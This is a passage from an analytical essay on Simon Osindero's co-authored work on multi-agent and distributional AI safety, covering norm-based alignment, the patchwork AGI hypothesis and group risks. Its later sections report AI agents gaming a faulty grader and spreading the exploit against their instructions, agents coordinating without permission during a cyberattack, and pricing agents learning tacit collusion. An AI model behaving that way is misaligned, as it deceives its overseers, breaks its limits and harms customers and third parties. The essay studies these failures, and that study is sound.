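# Simon Osindero's case for multi-agent and distributional approaches to AI safety

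## Osindero's work and the theory of appropriate behaviour

Simon Osindero, a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind, co-authored six papers, published between December 2024 and March 2026, on how AI systems fit into a society of people and other AI systems. Their overall position is that making each AI system safe by itself will not be enough. Developers and governments also have to shape the interactions between AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on their surroundings) and the norms, markets and institutions that surround those interactions.

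### Career and papers

Osindero came to AI from neuroscience. The Org's profile *Simon Osindero* lists study at Cambridge and Toronto and a doctorate in computational neuroscience from University College London. In 2006 he published "A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets" with Geoffrey Hinton and Yee-Whye Teh. They showed how to train a neural network of many layers one layer at a time. Most researchers then thought such deep networks were too hard to train, and the paper helped start the deep-learning revival. Osindero later co-founded LookFlow, which Yahoo bought for its deep-learning technology, and worked at Yahoo before joining DeepMind, where he is a principal research scientist.

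Most of his output has nothing to do with safety. A bibliography under the heading *Simon Osindero* counts at least 67 papers between 2002 and 2025, among them work on image generation and on how much data a language model of a given size needs. The social turn is recent. It starts around 2023 with Concordia, a software framework for simulating groups of people with language models, and continues in these papers:

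- December 2024: Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, explained how people judge what conduct fits a setting and what AI developers should learn from it. Joel Leibo of DeepMind heads a list of fourteen authors.
- May 2025: Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, turned the theory against the search for one correct set of human values. William Cunningham, Sébastien Krier and Manfred Diaz are the other authors.
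- September 2025: "Virtual Agent Economies", with Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin, Leibo, Julian Jacobs, Cunningham and Iason Gabriel, is about markets in which AI agents trade with one another.
- December 2025, since revised: *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), with Tomašev, Franklin, Jacobs and Krier, is about the chance that general intelligence will first appear in a network of lesser agents.
- February 2026: *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), with Tomašev and Franklin, is about how to hand an agent a task together with authority and responsibility for it.
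- March 2026: "AI Agent Traps", with Franklin, Tomašev, Jacobs and Leibo, is a catalogue of the ways in which hostile web content can hijack an agent.

There is no known talk, interview or post in which Osindero sets out this position alone. The podcast publisher TWIML lists one episode with him, on trends in reinforcement learning in 2018. In a talk at MIT, *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Leibo (2025) described the first paper as the work of "me and my team". The claims therefore belong to groups of authors. Being named on a paper is fair evidence that an author accepts its main argument and thought it worth publishing, but it doesn't show who had the idea, how confident each author is, or whether one of them would have made the claims more mildly alone.

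The six papers together show Osindero's role more clearly than any one of them does. He is the only author they share, and he is always listed last, a position that machine-learning researchers usually give to a senior colleague who guided the work. The May 2025 paper also comes close to a personal statement, since its six authors declare that the opinions are their own and not those of Google DeepMind as a whole.

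### Aligning one model at a time

Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers, its users or society intend. Most alignment research studies one system at a time. *Distributional AGI Safety* attributes this focus to an assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task humans can routinely do, will arrive as a single system.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a language model that can already continue a text. Human raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and under the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$. Finally, the language model produces answers, and training shifts it towards those with high scores, with a penalty for differing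 too much from the original model.

Leibo and colleagues think the result often does not measure what humans prefer, although many people assume it does. A company can give its raters a detailed rubric, and raters who follow it behave less like voters than like a jury applying someone else's rules. The model then learns the company's idea of good conduct.

The other method, constitutional AI, makes those rules explicit. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2022. Developers write a list of principles in ordinary language. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, an AI model replaces the human raters. It compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices supply the reward.

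Either way, one model learns one set of habits and applies it in every conversation. Leibo and colleagues object to using the techniques to instil a single standard everywhere. They don't object to the techniques themselves, and would like small communities to use them as well as large companies.

### How people judge what is appropriate

The core of the theory comes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. They argued that people mostly decide what to do by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does someone like me do in a situation like this?

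Leibo and colleagues turn the questions into a procedure that a computer can run. A language model uses stored memories to answer the first two, both answers go into the prompt for the third, and the answer to the third is the action. The procedure needs no numerical reward. They propose that human decisions work in much the same way, by completing familiar patterns. They defend this bold claim about the brain as a useful way to think about people, without insisting that it describes how people really are.

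An example from the philosopher Peter Railton shows some of what such a theory has to explain. Martha, stranded overnight in Dallas, rings an old college friend and stays at her house. Looking for something to read that night, she passes over the friend's diaries without a thought and chooses short stories, although the diaries would have interested her more. In the morning she helps herself to food from the fridge. If she had missed a connection in Tokyo, she would have hesitated even to ring a former classmate there, because she would not have known how he might take it.

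Rules of this sort depend on the situation, a person's role and the culture, and people mostly follow them without thinking. Leibo and colleagues explain their origin by starting with conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval. A norm exists when a pattern of *sanctioning* has become a convention across much of a society. Norms therefore persist because people have learned to sanction behaviour, even when they have no personal stake in the matter.

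The weight of precedent gets a formal test. Let $m$ be a person's memory, $o$ what the person now observes, $a$ the usual response, and $z(o,m)$ the state of mind that the two produce. Now edit the memory so that some different response $a'$ replaces $a$ in every similar episode, and call the edited memory $m'$. The person is sensitive to convention if

$$p(a \mid z(o,m')) < p(a \mid z(o,m)) \quad \text{and} \quad p(a \mid z(o,m')) < p(a' \mid z(o,m')).$$

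In words, the old response becomes less likely than it was, and less likely than the new one. For example, someone whose every memory of "hello" had been changed to "duck duck duck" would start greeting people that way. A technique that people copy because it works better than the alternatives does not count as a convention.

Norms are partly arbitrary in that a different history would have produced different ones, but people still care about them. The authors recall religious dissenters who accepted heavy persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. One person can rarely change a norm alone, because everyone else still disapproves of breaking it, but a determined minority sometimes can. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, whole groups switched to a new convention once about a quarter of their members held to it.

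People cannot state many of their norms. Nobody can write down exactly how close to stand to a stranger, though everyone notices a breach. Leibo and colleagues therefore expect written rules for AI to work for broad prohibitions, such as a ban on obscenity, but to do worse at fine distinctions between settings. For those distinctions, they want AI systems to learn from sanctions, both those that users direct at the system and those it observes people directing at each other. They expect this to work as well for machines as for humans.

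*NormGym* (2026) introduced a test in which language-model agents have to work out a community's unfamiliar norms through interaction. The agents learned from their own violations but not from watching others break or keep the rules, and training did little to improve this. So far, this counts against the proposal where it most needs to succeed, because an agent that can learn local norms only by breaking them will offend many people.

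### One model behind two apps

A recurring illustration compares a comedy-writing assistant with a customer-service assistant. In the longest version, both are apps on one phone, with a red icon for comedy writing and a blue one for technical support, and the same language model runs both. The user can do the same things in either app, but by tapping the red icon accepts a different set of norms. Someone who opens the comedy app for help with a technical fault therefore has a weak case for complaining about the jokes, whereas the same joke from the support app is a real failure.

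A model that applies one standard to both settings has to suit the less forgiving one. According to Leibo and colleagues, this is why chatbots so often sound like a corporate helpline. They lack information about who the user is and what the conversation is for, so bland language is the only safe choice. Leibo and colleagues propose supplying more context and letting developers and communities adapt copies of a common base model to their own settings. They say this is not an argument about capability, since a single system might be able to do everything and would still need to behave differently in different places. The argument therefore does not depend on the later idea of patchwork AGI, in which general capability belongs to a network of agents rather than to any single member.

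The two apps alone, though, do not show that universal values are a poor target. A single universal principle, such as that nobody should have to put up with crude humour they did not ask for, would allow the joke in the red app and forbid it in the blue one. The case also needs the premise that people's disagreements about values will persist, which Leibo and colleagues supply in the May 2025 paper.

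Leibo and colleagues argue mainly against a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. This works only if people's wishes would converge under those conditions. Leibo and colleagues call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They drop the assumption, pointing to disputes that persist despite education, information and time to think.

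They add an argument from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguished thick morality, which is detailed and specific to one culture, from the thin morality that all cultures might share. Everyone may favour fairness, for instance, but some people mean equal shares, others mean shares according to need or effort, and others mean respect for rank. A principle thin enough for all of them to accept gives an AI system little guidance when it has to divide something. The people who write the principles also can't easily keep their own culture out, because the local parts of their morality feel as binding to them as the shared parts. The authors would therefore ask how people who differ manage to live together, rather than which values humanity has in common. In practice, this means spreading decisions about AI conduct over many overlapping authorities, from individual users to governments.

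These arguments count more against a complete moral code than against a short list of prohibitions. Leibo and colleagues' own design makes the base model's provider responsible for fundamental safeguards in every app built on it, and somebody has to decide what those safeguards are. Persistent disagreement also does not settle whether people would agree under ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. Some alignment researchers already start from disagreement. Those working on "pluralistic alignment" try to make a single model represent many views, and one such system drafts statements that members of a divided group can accept. Leibo and colleagues answer that they would prefer many differently governed AIs to one that represents everybody.

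### When the norms are unjust

If appropriate conduct is whatever a community sustains through approval and disapproval, then cruelty can count as appropriate. Leibo and colleagues concede this early in the 2024 paper. Slave-owning societies considered slavery proper. For a present-day case, they cite Linda Babcock and colleagues, who found that women volunteer for thankless tasks more often than men and more often say yes when asked. Leibo and colleagues conclude that "appropriate" does not correspond neatly to "morally good".

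They reply in part that the theory also accounts for reform. Rosa Parks publicly broke a norm to weaken it. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, which let researchers show that the change in the law had itself shifted attitudes. This is a reasonable description of people, but it is less reassuring as a design for machines, because a system that learned appropriate behaviour from the prevailing sanctions in Alabama in 1955 would have learned to disapprove of Parks.

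They also rely on people's freedom to leave a community whose AI offends them, and on the base-model provider's power to refuse some uses. They acknowledge that leaving is hard for anyone with close ties to the group. They also consider an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and say that whether the provider should step in will depend on circumstances and the law. The freedom to leave does not protect the people such a chatbot vilifies, because they never joined the network.

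Leibo and colleagues respond to the charge of relativism by arguing that the content of norms varies, but the ways groups learn, adapt and settle disputes can be rigorously studied and improved. They call this pragmatism, and its purpose is to keep conflict from spiralling out of control. But a stable society is not necessarily just. In the same paper, they list coercion and inertia among the forces that keep a society stable, so a stable order may be one that its victims have no power to upset. Choosing between two stable orders requires a standard that the theory does not provide.

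In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues expect that AI agents that deal mainly with each other could develop their own norms, perhaps with sanctions such as cutting off another agent's data, computing power or network access. They warn that if humans cannot sanction the machines, those norms could drift dangerously away from human values.

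## Whether general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Osindero and his four co-authors propose that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, an idea they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis. A patchwork AGI is a group of agents that each fall short of AGI alone but reach it together because their skills and tools complement one another.

Let $T$ be the set of tasks that humans routinely do, $S_i$ the tasks that agent $i$ can do reliably by itself, and $S(N)$ the tasks that the whole network $N$ can do reliably. The network is a patchwork AGI if $S(N)$ covers $T$ and no single $S_i$ does. $S(N)$ can contain tasks that no member can do reliably alone, because agents can split up a job. It can also lack tasks that a member could have done alone, if the agents garble the information they pass to each other.

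### What counts as a patchwork

A single model that calls its own sub-agents is the hardest case to classify. If the model could have done the whole job itself with more time, the sub-agents only save time and the ability belongs to the model. Otherwise, the model and its sub-agents form a small patchwork, even when one company runs all of it. Osindero and his co-authors don't make this distinction themselves, and they allow the members of a patchwork to be copies of one base model.

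A modular AGI that a company builds on purpose also has many parts, but its developers know what they are making and can build in safeguards as they go. Osindero and his co-authors therefore worry more about a network that becomes general without anyone having planned it. An ordinary firm whose staff use AI falls outside the definition, since people set its goals and coordinate its work.

The main precedent is Comprehensive AI Services, which Eric Drexler proposed in his 2019 report "Reframing Superintelligence". Drexler argued that very advanced capabilities would more likely come from many coordinated services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. Together, such services need not form anything with goals of its own. Osindero and his co-authors are more concerned about this possibility. Drawing on philosophers who study corporations, they argue that a group can have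 aims and beliefs that differ from its members', and they think this might also be true of a group of AI agents.

Séb Krier, one of the five authors, goes further in a post that the blog New Savanna reprinted as *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025). Krier rejects the picture of AGI as a "Sand God" or a separate species and compares AI to a stock market or a government department. Krier expects many specialised systems of different sizes because customers want cheap tools that suit their needs, and thinks debates about AGI neglect this demand. The joint paper says only that a patchwork is plausible enough to prepare for.

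Krier's point about demand doesn't settle which kind of system will reach AGI first. Cheap specialists may do most jobs in an economy even when one expensive general model, which few people use for everyday work, can already do them all.

### The argument and its worked example

The case for the hypothesis has four premises:

1. Individual agents have uneven skills, and none of them is general.
2. Agents can combine their skills by delegating tasks and routing each one to whichever agent does it best.
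3. Cheap specialists and shared communication protocols will make dense networks of agents worth running.
4. Such a network may therefore become general before any of its members does, and people may not notice when it happens.

The paper illustrates the second premise with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code on the figures to analyse trends, and agent A writes the summary. The paper stipulates that none of the four could produce the report alone.

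These agents differ mostly in their tools. Agent A might well manage the whole report if it had a search engine, a document parser and somewhere to run code. The example shows how pooling works, but it gives no reason to think that a pool would become general sooner than one well-equipped agent.

### How patchy single agents still are

As evidence of uneven skills, *Distributional AGI Safety* cites models that reason at doctoral level on hard problems but make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. It also cites a time horizon below three hours for most models on software tasks, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and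 found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The three-hour figure is out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the figure at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in January 2026, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast and getting harder to measure.

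These numbers are rough. Cotra's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the increase from three hours to about 12 looks like a real gain.

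Agents perform far worse on everyday work than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these extrapolations with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes agents' performance as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites results from that report. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving running models.

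Models also have weak judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models have moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at this task. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

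Single agents are still patchy, so the premise holds even without its three-hour figure. But a network can only make up for its members' gaps if those gaps differ. If every leading model lacks the same research judgment, a thousand of them in a network will probably lack it too. The authors count it as an advantage that members may be copies of one base model, since this could reduce misalignment within the group, but copies have the same gaps and can differ only in their tools, access and scaffolding (the prompts and control code around the model). At least for work with checkable answers, a single model now looks more likely to get there before a network than it did when the paper came out.

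### When a team beats one agent

The risk of failure grows as agents pass work along a chain. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, the whole chain succeeds with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ when nobody checks the work. A checker that catches and repairs four-fifths of the mistakes raises the success rate of each step to 99% and that of the chain to about 90%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but copies of one model may well make the same mistakes.

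Errors compound in the same way when one agent does all ten steps, so compounding alone is not an argument against networks. Networks add handovers between agents. If each of the nine handovers has a 2% chance of losing something essential, the unchecked chain's chance of success falls from 60% to about 50%.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of single agents with four kinds of team. The experiments tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations, with the same prompts and tools and a matched computing budget. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program combines their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks it. Agents in a decentralised team debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct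 contact between its members.

Results depended heavily on the task. The table gives the change in average success relative to a single agent, for the best and worst kind of team on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | An entry-level analyst's research | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | +9.2% | −35% |
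| Workbench | Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On the remaining benchmark, which uses command-line tasks, independent teams gained 2% and centralised ones lost 19%.

The finance result is the best evidence for the hypothesis, and it resembles the authors' own example. A single agent averaged 0.349 and a centralised team 0.631. The single agent worked through news and filings one after another and covered too little, whereas a team could search them in parallel. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent would look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though this information was all visible at once, and used up its budget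 on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This counts against general intelligence appearing first in a network, because the individual agents keep improving. The evidence for the threshold is weak, though. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users* that the statistical effect behind it does not remain significant under Kim and colleagues' own stricter correction, and that Kim and colleagues offer the threshold only as a practical rule.

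Kim and colleagues also used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause. They report this as error amplification, which was 17.2 times for independent teams, whose work is unchecked, and 4.4 times for centralised ones. Checking helps, but the rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, rather than 17.2.

Yang and Shi tested teams of agents in customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations on airline, retail and telecom problems. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that handled the database and an adviser on company policy. It scored 28 points below a single agent on average. When they lifted the budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model writes) as the single agent usually did. The design was partly responsible.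 The orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. A better-designed team might have done better, but agents from different companies will often know little about each other's tools.

Neither experiment tests the hypothesis directly. In each comparison one model played every role, so the finance gain came from dividing the work rather than from combining specialists with complementary skills. Both experiments also kept computing budgets roughly equal, which is the right way to test whether a team is efficient. But a patchwork AGI would only have to be possible, not efficient, since someone might pay several times more for work that no single agent could do at any price. The closest test would give a team of different specialists tasks that its strongest member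 fails even with every member's tools and the whole team's budget.

### Whether specialists survive

*Distributional AGI Safety* assumes that a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper systems that are good enough. Even if frontier models become much cheaper, the paper says, specialists may still undercut them slightly. Shared protocols make these specialists easier to combine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard way to connect a model to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. If connecting agents becomes almost free, the paper says, the network could grow dense faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. If connecting them stays costly, the network will stay sparse and the risk will come later.

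A slight price advantage may not be enough. Suppose a job costs $c_g$ with a general model and $c_s$ with a specialist, and that finding, briefing and checking the specialist costs $h$. The specialist is worth using only if

$$c_s + h < c_g.$$

If a task costs 10 cents on a general model and 6 cents on a specialist, the specialist is still cheaper after 2 cents of overhead. If both models' prices then fall by four-fifths, the specialist saves only 0.8 cents before overhead, so the same 2 cents of overhead makes it more expensive. Protocols can reduce the cost of finding and briefing an agent, but they do much less to reduce the cost of checking its work.

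A single agent can also have specialist knowledge. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to turn a team into one agent with a library of skills, which came close to the team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. Once the library passed a certain size, the agent got worse at picking the right skill, mainly because some skills were too similar, and sorting them into a hierarchy helped. That leaves some room for separate specialists, but a general model that loads the right skill for each job would be a single agent, so progress on such models leads away from a patchwork of agents.

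Differences in access are likely to last longer than differences in price. A general model cannot change an airline booking without the airline's permission, however clever it becomes, and a hospital may let only its own agent read patient records. Networks of agents would therefore still be useful even if one model were better than every specialist at everything. But such a network would combine permissions more than intelligence, and a single AGI with the same permissions could do the same work.

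### Noticing that it has happened

A network of agents is harder to test than a single model because it has no release date and perhaps no owner. Osindero and his co-authors think a network might become general slowly, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when somebody adds an orchestrator that is better at assigning work. It might even become general without an orchestrator, if agents find each other through directories and buy the skills they lack.

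They propose watching for several signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects to count as general.
- The hardest tasks that the best coalitions can manage keep getting harder, and new collaborations keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Some agents settle into a stable, densely connected group that exchanges a great deal of information, which the authors call an "intelligence core".
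- Problem-solving ability jumps while the agents also gather resources and coordinate more closely.

Only the first sign matches the definition, and it is very hard to check. Showing that each member fails alone means testing every one with enough time and suitable tools. Finding the best coalition is harder still, because thirty agents can form more than a billion groups and nobody can test them all.

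A dense group of agents is easier to find, provided one company can see all the traffic, but it may be weak evidence of general intelligence. A payment service and the shops that use it would also form a stable, busy cluster. The authors acknowledge that existing methods, designed for human social networks, would need to track skills as well as contacts, and to cope with agents that owners copy, delete and restart. General intelligence may also emerge gradually, with no threshold to detect, so they suggest tracking trends too. METR already has trouble measuring single models that it can test without time pressure, so for now general intelligence in a network seems more likely to go unnoticed than to be reliably detected.

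### People as hired parts

The definition is harder to apply when the network can hire people. The authors concede that this arguably makes the idea trivial, because almost any competent organiser of work could complete almost any task with human help. They therefore make the definition depend on who is in charge. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs, the network still counts as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense".

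A network that pays a technician to install a server seems to fit. A network that sends every difficult judgment to human experts and combines their replies is a less clear case. Each request is narrow, but the experts supply the judgment that METR found current models to be short of. Control over the work therefore can't be the only test. It would also help to know how much the network could do without the experts.

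The weaker sense may matter as much for safety as the strict one. A network that directs people towards its own goals could be dangerous whether or not it counts as generally intelligent, and the people it hires may not know what they are contributing to.

### If one model arrives first

*Distributional AGI Safety* concludes that research on aligning groups of agents is crucial whether AGI first appears as a patchwork or as a single system, since several AGIs could also meet, trade and work together. This conclusion is easier to defend than the patchwork hypothesis, because experiments so far have shown no clear advantage for a patchwork over a single model, while companies have many reasons to connect agents in either case.

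Safeguards for a market of AGIs would have to withstand more than those for a market of limited specialists, which can rely partly on each member being unable to do much alone. The fallback argument also needs separate support for the claim that agents which behave well separately can still do harm together, because the mere existence of many interacting agents is not a danger.

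## Why aligning each agent may not make the group safe

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Osindero and his co-authors argue that interacting agents may do harm that nobody could have predicted by studying each agent alone. A group can therefore be unsafe even if every member is safe. Suppose one hospital agent can read patient records but cannot send anything out of the building, and another can send email but cannot see the records. Together they can leak a diagnosis, though neither could alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this kind of failure is possible when a forbidden result requires several capabilities at once. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input when acting alone but unsafe together.

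These proofs rule out a general guarantee, but only experiments can show how often and how badly real groups go wrong. Small faults in individual agents may spread and combine, and better training of each agent could fix this. But the group may also harm somebody else while every agent serves its own user faithfully, in which case the agents have no such faults for training to correct.

### Faithful agents and high prices

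Two shops sell the same product, and each owner tells an AI agent to earn as much profit as possible over time. Every day, each agent picks a high or low price. The table gives the day's profits, with shop A's first.

| | B charges low | B charges high |
|---|---|---|
| A charges low | 5, 5 | 10, 2 |
| A charges high | 2, 10 | 8, 8 |

If the agents met only once, each would do better with the low price whatever the other did, and customers would benefit. But they meet every day. An agent that undercuts its rival gains 2 today. If the rival responds with one day of low prices, the agent that undercut earns 5 tomorrow instead of 8. Let $\delta$ be the weight an agent gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Undercutting does not pay if

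$$3\delta \geq 2, \quad \text{that is, } \delta \geq \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

An agent that values future profit almost as much as current profit will therefore keep its price high if it expects this response. Customers pay these high prices even though the agents have no agreement and each does exactly what its owner asked.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn such a strategy by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the long-run value of charging price $a$ in situation $s$. Here the situation is the set of prices that the firms charged recently. After earning profit $\pi$ and reaching a new situation $s'$, the program updates its estimate:

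$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how much each new experience changes the program's estimates. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. The programs had no instructions to collude, no way to communicate, and no prior knowledge of the market. They consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price, though somewhat less than a monopolist would.

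High prices alone could just mean that the programs had learned badly. In earlier work by other researchers, algorithms that had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a rival, also ended up with high prices. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked the programs' strategies as well as their prices. A price cut led to a period of low prices as punishment, and then prices gradually rose again. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew but was still substantial with three or four. The main caveat is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which would take centuries at one price change a day, although prices began to rise much earlier.

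Later research suggests that collusion is not inevitable, and that more complex programs can collude too. According to the evidence reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), whether prices end up competitive depends on the algorithm's design, especially on whether it also learns from what other prices would have earned. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites experiments in which firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating directly.

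Whether the pricing agents count as aligned depends on whose intentions matter. An agent that passed up these profits would benefit society at its owner's expense. Telling the agents to obey the law may not help, because competition law typically targets explicit agreements and these agents make none. If an aligned agent is instead defined as one that never contributes to a collective harm, a group of aligned agents is safe by definition, but nobody could establish that an agent was aligned without knowing which other agents it would meet.

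### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Leibo, Franklin, Krier and Gabriel, who have all written papers with Osindero, are among the contributors. The report describes three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas untrained models failed in two.
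- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that they could have improved for at least one of them without making any other worse off. In a test of 15 language models that shared fisheries, pastures or the right to pollute, even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of cases.
- Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* adds that they rose only when both had adopted it. That pattern fits collusion well, though market data cannot reveal what the software had learned.

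Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which greater ability may make worse, because in those cases the agents' goals themselves differ from what people want. Aligning each agent with its own user doesn't resolve conflicts between the users. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that in shared work, giving each user a separate agent can itself cause coordination problems and worsen the group's results. A team lead can help, but agents that meet by chance may not have one.

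### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents is a clear case of a fault that spread. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a formal language that a program could check. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that the experiment was designed as a case study of how a large group collaborates, not as a test of cheating. Agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library of every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only the grading program enforced the ban.

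Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the group honestly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader, and over the next 27 minutes the method spread and the group "solved" the other 34. Nine agents ignored the ban and cheated, and five more hesitated before joining in. Another 24 refused and reported or protested against the cheating, while the remaining 62 never noticed it. So nearly two-thirds of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating objected. One filed bug reports and went on strike until the organisers restored fair play. But nobody was monitoring the complaints channel, and the objectors could not stop the cheats themselves.

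The set-up also rewarded cheating. A problem left the pool once the grader accepted a proof, so honest agents kept losing problems to agents that cheated and did far less work. Some agents saw false proofs enter the library without any penalty and decided that the warning in their instructions was a bluff.

One agent is enough to start this in a large group. If each of 100 agents independently had a 1% chance of finding and using the flaw, the chance that at least one would do so would be $1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. A shared library then makes the method available to all the others. Neither account mentions a comparison in which 100 agents worked separately, so it is hard to tell how many of the 14 agents that cheated would have done so anyway. The five that changed their minds are the best evidence that contact with the group altered behaviour, rather than just passing on a technique.

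In 2026, OpenAI agents also coordinated without permission, in one case during a cyberattack on another company. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, and that the group probably made individual failures worse. Anderson also notes that agents were unlikely to find the others' message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The case is therefore weak evidence about well-behaved agents.

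### Faulty groups or faulty members

A better test compares a team with a single agent that runs the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this on 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Ten were consultancy tasks that required a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, in situations where real companies had got into trouble with US regulators. The other two were software tasks, which involved building a news recommender and a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal fitted the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For the software tasks, it measured how much misinformation the recommender promoted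 and how many sepsis cases the system missed.

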